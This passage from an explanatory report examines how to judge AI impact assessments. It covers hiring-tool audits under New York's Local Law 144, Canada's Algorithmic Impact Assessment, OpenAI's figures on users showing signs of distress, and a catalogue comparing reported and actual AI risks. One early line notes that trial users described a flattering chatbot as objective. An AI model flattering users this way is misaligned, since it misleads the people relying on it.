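| Usage data | Changes in behaviour, such as longer sessions | The reason for the change, and anyone who isn't a user |
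| Surveys | Experiences that leave no trace in an organisation's records | Harm that people can't detect in themselves, and people who have left |
| Outside audits | Breaches of a set standard | Anything outside that standard, or outside the data the auditor receives |

Complaints would have been a poor way for the housing association to detect harm. A tenant who reports a broken boiler as "heating not good" is unlikely to write a long letter about the repair queue, so the people waiting longest would also have complained least. Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness for chatbots, because people in the trials tended to describe a flattering model as objective.

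The association already had better evidence in its own records. If it noted each tenant's language, it could compare every month how many days each language group waits between report and repair. It could also decide beforehand how to respond to a gap, for example by having staff stop using the ranking if one group waits more than two days longer than another for two months running, until they find the cause. It could also introduce the system on half its estates first and use the other half to measure how long tenants wait without it.

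### What developers, researchers and reporters record

Assessors can compile a list of harms to watch for from developers' warnings, researchers' predictions or past incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares all three.

The researchers took developers' views from model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risk, down from 17% in 2022. Most of those sections had not been filled in, and 52,983 still contained the template's default text. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, included any real information about risk. Developers who took part in a related study, *RiskRAG* (2025), said they usually concentrated on the technical parts of a card and often overlooked risks.

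The team used the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, to represent researchers' views. It used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database to represent actual harm. It had GPT-4o sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. The first row below combines two of these categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
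|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content; system failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly reported problems they could test for, such as a model struggling with long texts or performing worse for some groups. Those concerns were justified, since bias and system failures made up about half of the incidents. But developers wrote little about misuse, which also made up a smaller share of researchers' concerns than of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

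Rao and colleagues report that the governance and societal risks that researchers emphasize account for fewer than 15% of incidents. That figure appears to combine the last three rows of the table, which add up to 14%. Privacy and security makes up more than half of that total, and the two most plainly societal categories account for only 6% of incidents.

GPT-4o's labels matched the repository's human labels 83% of the time, and some risks fit several categories. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but sorting errors alone probably don't explain the gap between 18% and 4%.

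### Do researchers exaggerate societal risk?

A sceptic could argue that if AI were seriously damaging jobs, equality or human agency, more of the damage would be known by now. Incident data can correct expert judgements, as the figures on fraud show.

But the percentages measure different things. The repository counts the separate risks researchers have described, which doesn't show how likely those risks are. The incident database counts each event once, so a single deepfake scam counts as much as Robodebt, which billed about 433,000 people.

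The result also depends on what "societal" means. Japan's ministries classify discriminatory outputs, misuse and disinformation as societal risks. If Rao and colleagues had used that scheme, societal risks would probably have accounted for more than half of the incidents.

The most important objection is that the database relies on news reports, which are more likely to cover events with a date and a victim. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. CSET's count of integration harms probably has the same bias. When employers hire fewer beginners, a reporter can't point to a particular day when the harm occurred. Economists noticed the change only by comparing payroll records for millions of people.

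But if a lack of incidents never counts against a predicted harm, nobody can show that the prediction was wrong. Anyone who predicts a slow harm should say which records would reveal it, and by when. The payroll records fit the prediction that beginners would find fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but they count against predictions that mass job losses would have begun by now.

Incident data are therefore a good guide to misuse and sudden failures, and a poor reason to give a slow harm a low rating.

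### A small share of a very large number

A company that runs a chatbot can search its users' conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common such signs are in an ordinary week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the blog post *OpenAI Sharpens Its Safety Rules As Users Lean Emotionally On ChatGPT* (2025), so even a tiny percentage of them is a great many people.

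| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. At the same rate, a company with 5,000 users would have seven or eight a week who show signs of suicidal planning, and it might never hear about any of them.

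Because the signs are rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate these estimates. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users show a certain sign. A detector finds 80% of them, or 320,000, and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else, or about 400,000. The company would report about 720,000 cases, and more than half would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it gives no error rate with its estimates.

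A detector can also miss people. OpenAI writes in a later post that warning signs can be spread across many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. The work in that post deals with self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't yet cover someone who grows slightly more dependent each week.

The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT causes any of the distress, because OpenAI offers no comparison with similar people who don't use it.

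OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score on a test of emotional reliance rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version to 0.976 for the October version. The company made the test hard on purpose, so the scores don't show how often the model answers badly in everyday use. More importantly, the test measures answers against OpenAI's own definition of a good one. Clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even if every answer were ideal, users might still talk to ChatGPT for hours and see nobody else.

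OpenAI's commercial interests are one reason to want outside checks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing numbers that brought it bad publicity, but it chose the definitions and holds the data. It also warns that future figures may not be comparable with these, because its methods will change. It could run the old and new measures side by side for a few months to make them comparable. To learn whether users are better off, it could follow a random sample of volunteers and ask about their sleep, friendships and mood.

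### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test every year whether its results differ by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law or may have no tool that the law covers. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.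 Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Auditors calculate an *impact ratio* by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths test. Only nine of the 386 published ratios in the students' sample were that low. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail the test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Publishing a bad result can help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

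*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is less of a contradiction than it seems, because an audit with 30 ratios is included in the 53% even if only one of them is low. Missing data is the bigger problem, as the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits.

To see how much this matters, suppose a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this one, its true selection rate could be anywhere from

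s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x)

If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and half of the men, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. If another 25 applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40/125 (32%) or as high as 65/125 (52%), and the ratio could be anything from 0.64 to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely because it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group. The figure was 28% when the missing applicants were assumed to be spread across groups in the same way as the known ones.

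Some audits revealed even less. One used applicant scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit with little or no information about its own hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes such problems partly to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

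The city's enforcement was also weak. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it relied on complaints and received very few. An audit published by the state comptroller in December 2025 helps explain why. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the responsible department (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

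New York City's law on AI hiring tools has changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers that had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in the city. Whether applicants are better off is unknown, because employers don't have to publish audits of human recruiters. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

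### Canada's impact assessments

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has a longer record, though it began slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that, at one early point, departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that wrote the rule. By December 2023, the immigration department reported a perfect compliance score and more published assessments than any other federal body, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023).

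A perfect score shows that the department completed the required steps, but one of its assessments shows what those steps can miss. The department uses a system to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically approve some applicants' eligibility. Only officers can refuse a visa. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

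*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Applicants guessed at why officers had refused them and shared waiting times to estimate when they might get an answer. One person wrote that the official processing time had grown from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was expecting a baby in November and needed help from parents whose visa applications had failed.

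These accounts are weak evidence against the sorting system itself. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts were specifically about visitor visas, people with bad experiences may post more, and none of the posts shows that the system caused a delay. The system may well have shortened the wait for applicants it approved. But the assessment could have included a question about how long people in each group would wait, and the department could have measured those waits. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk allow a long written answer, so there is little room to describe a harm that the form's designers did not foresee.

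Canada's system has strengths that New York's lacks. Carrying out the safeguards required at a project's impact level doesn't lower that level, which can change only through a new assessment with updated information, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the assessment and the findings of any required peer review before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute spoke to an immigration lawyer who uses these documents to understand decisions about clients.

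The assessment process may also affect design. Expert reviewers of the visa system suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain, though it might have kept them even without the assessment.

Publishing more documents doesn't necessarily make a system easier to challenge. In November 2025, Canada released a register of 409 government AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that the register's entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's results or what they should do when those results are uncertain. A citizen can learn from the register that a system exists, but not how far an official relied on it.

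### Reports by platforms and data protection officers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including effects on fundamental rights, elections and mental well-being. Outside auditors check the companies' compliance, and the companies then publish reports. Companies did the first assessments in 2023, but the public could not read them until late 2024. By then a company may have changed the product. Unless the company dates each decision, readers also can't tell whether a safeguard resulted from the assessment or already existed.

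European Digital Rights, a campaign group, says most organisations use data protection assessments to look only at data security. This is the group's judgement, not a measured figure, but it is easy to check in a particular case by looking for a change made to the project to protect a right other than privacy.

### A checklist for judging an assessment

A reader can check whether an assessment has features whose absence has allowed harm elsewhere, even though nobody can observe what would have happened without the assessment.

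| Question | Evidence to ask for | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come before the decision? | A date earlier than the contract or launch, and the names of those who read it | Amsterdam's elected council heard about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to begin |
| Does it name people outside the user base? | Specific groups, and the harm each might suffer | The housing association's contract left out tenants who write little English |
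| Does it record a dissent? | The objection in the objector's own words, with a reply | Robodebt's Cabinet proposal omitted the warning that the plan needed new legislation |
| Could it have stopped the project? | A limit set in advance, and someone with the authority to refuse | Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool whatever its audit finds |
| Does it set a date and a measure for review? | The figure to collect, who will collect it, and the result that would force a change | Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of New York's 25 audit reports from 2023 |

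An assessment may contain no dissent because everyone agreed, but it helps to ask who had the chance to object and whether their jobs depended on the project. It is hardest to fake an answer to whether the organisation has ever refused, delayed or changed a project after an assessment. An organisation that never has may have had only good ideas, but it should be able to describe the result that would have made it stop.

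Smart Check does fairly well on this list, apart from the late notice to the elected council, and abandoning the model is a sign that the checks worked. When a project goes ahead, the evidence to look for is a decision that the assessment changed, such as removing applicants' age from Smart Check before its pilot.
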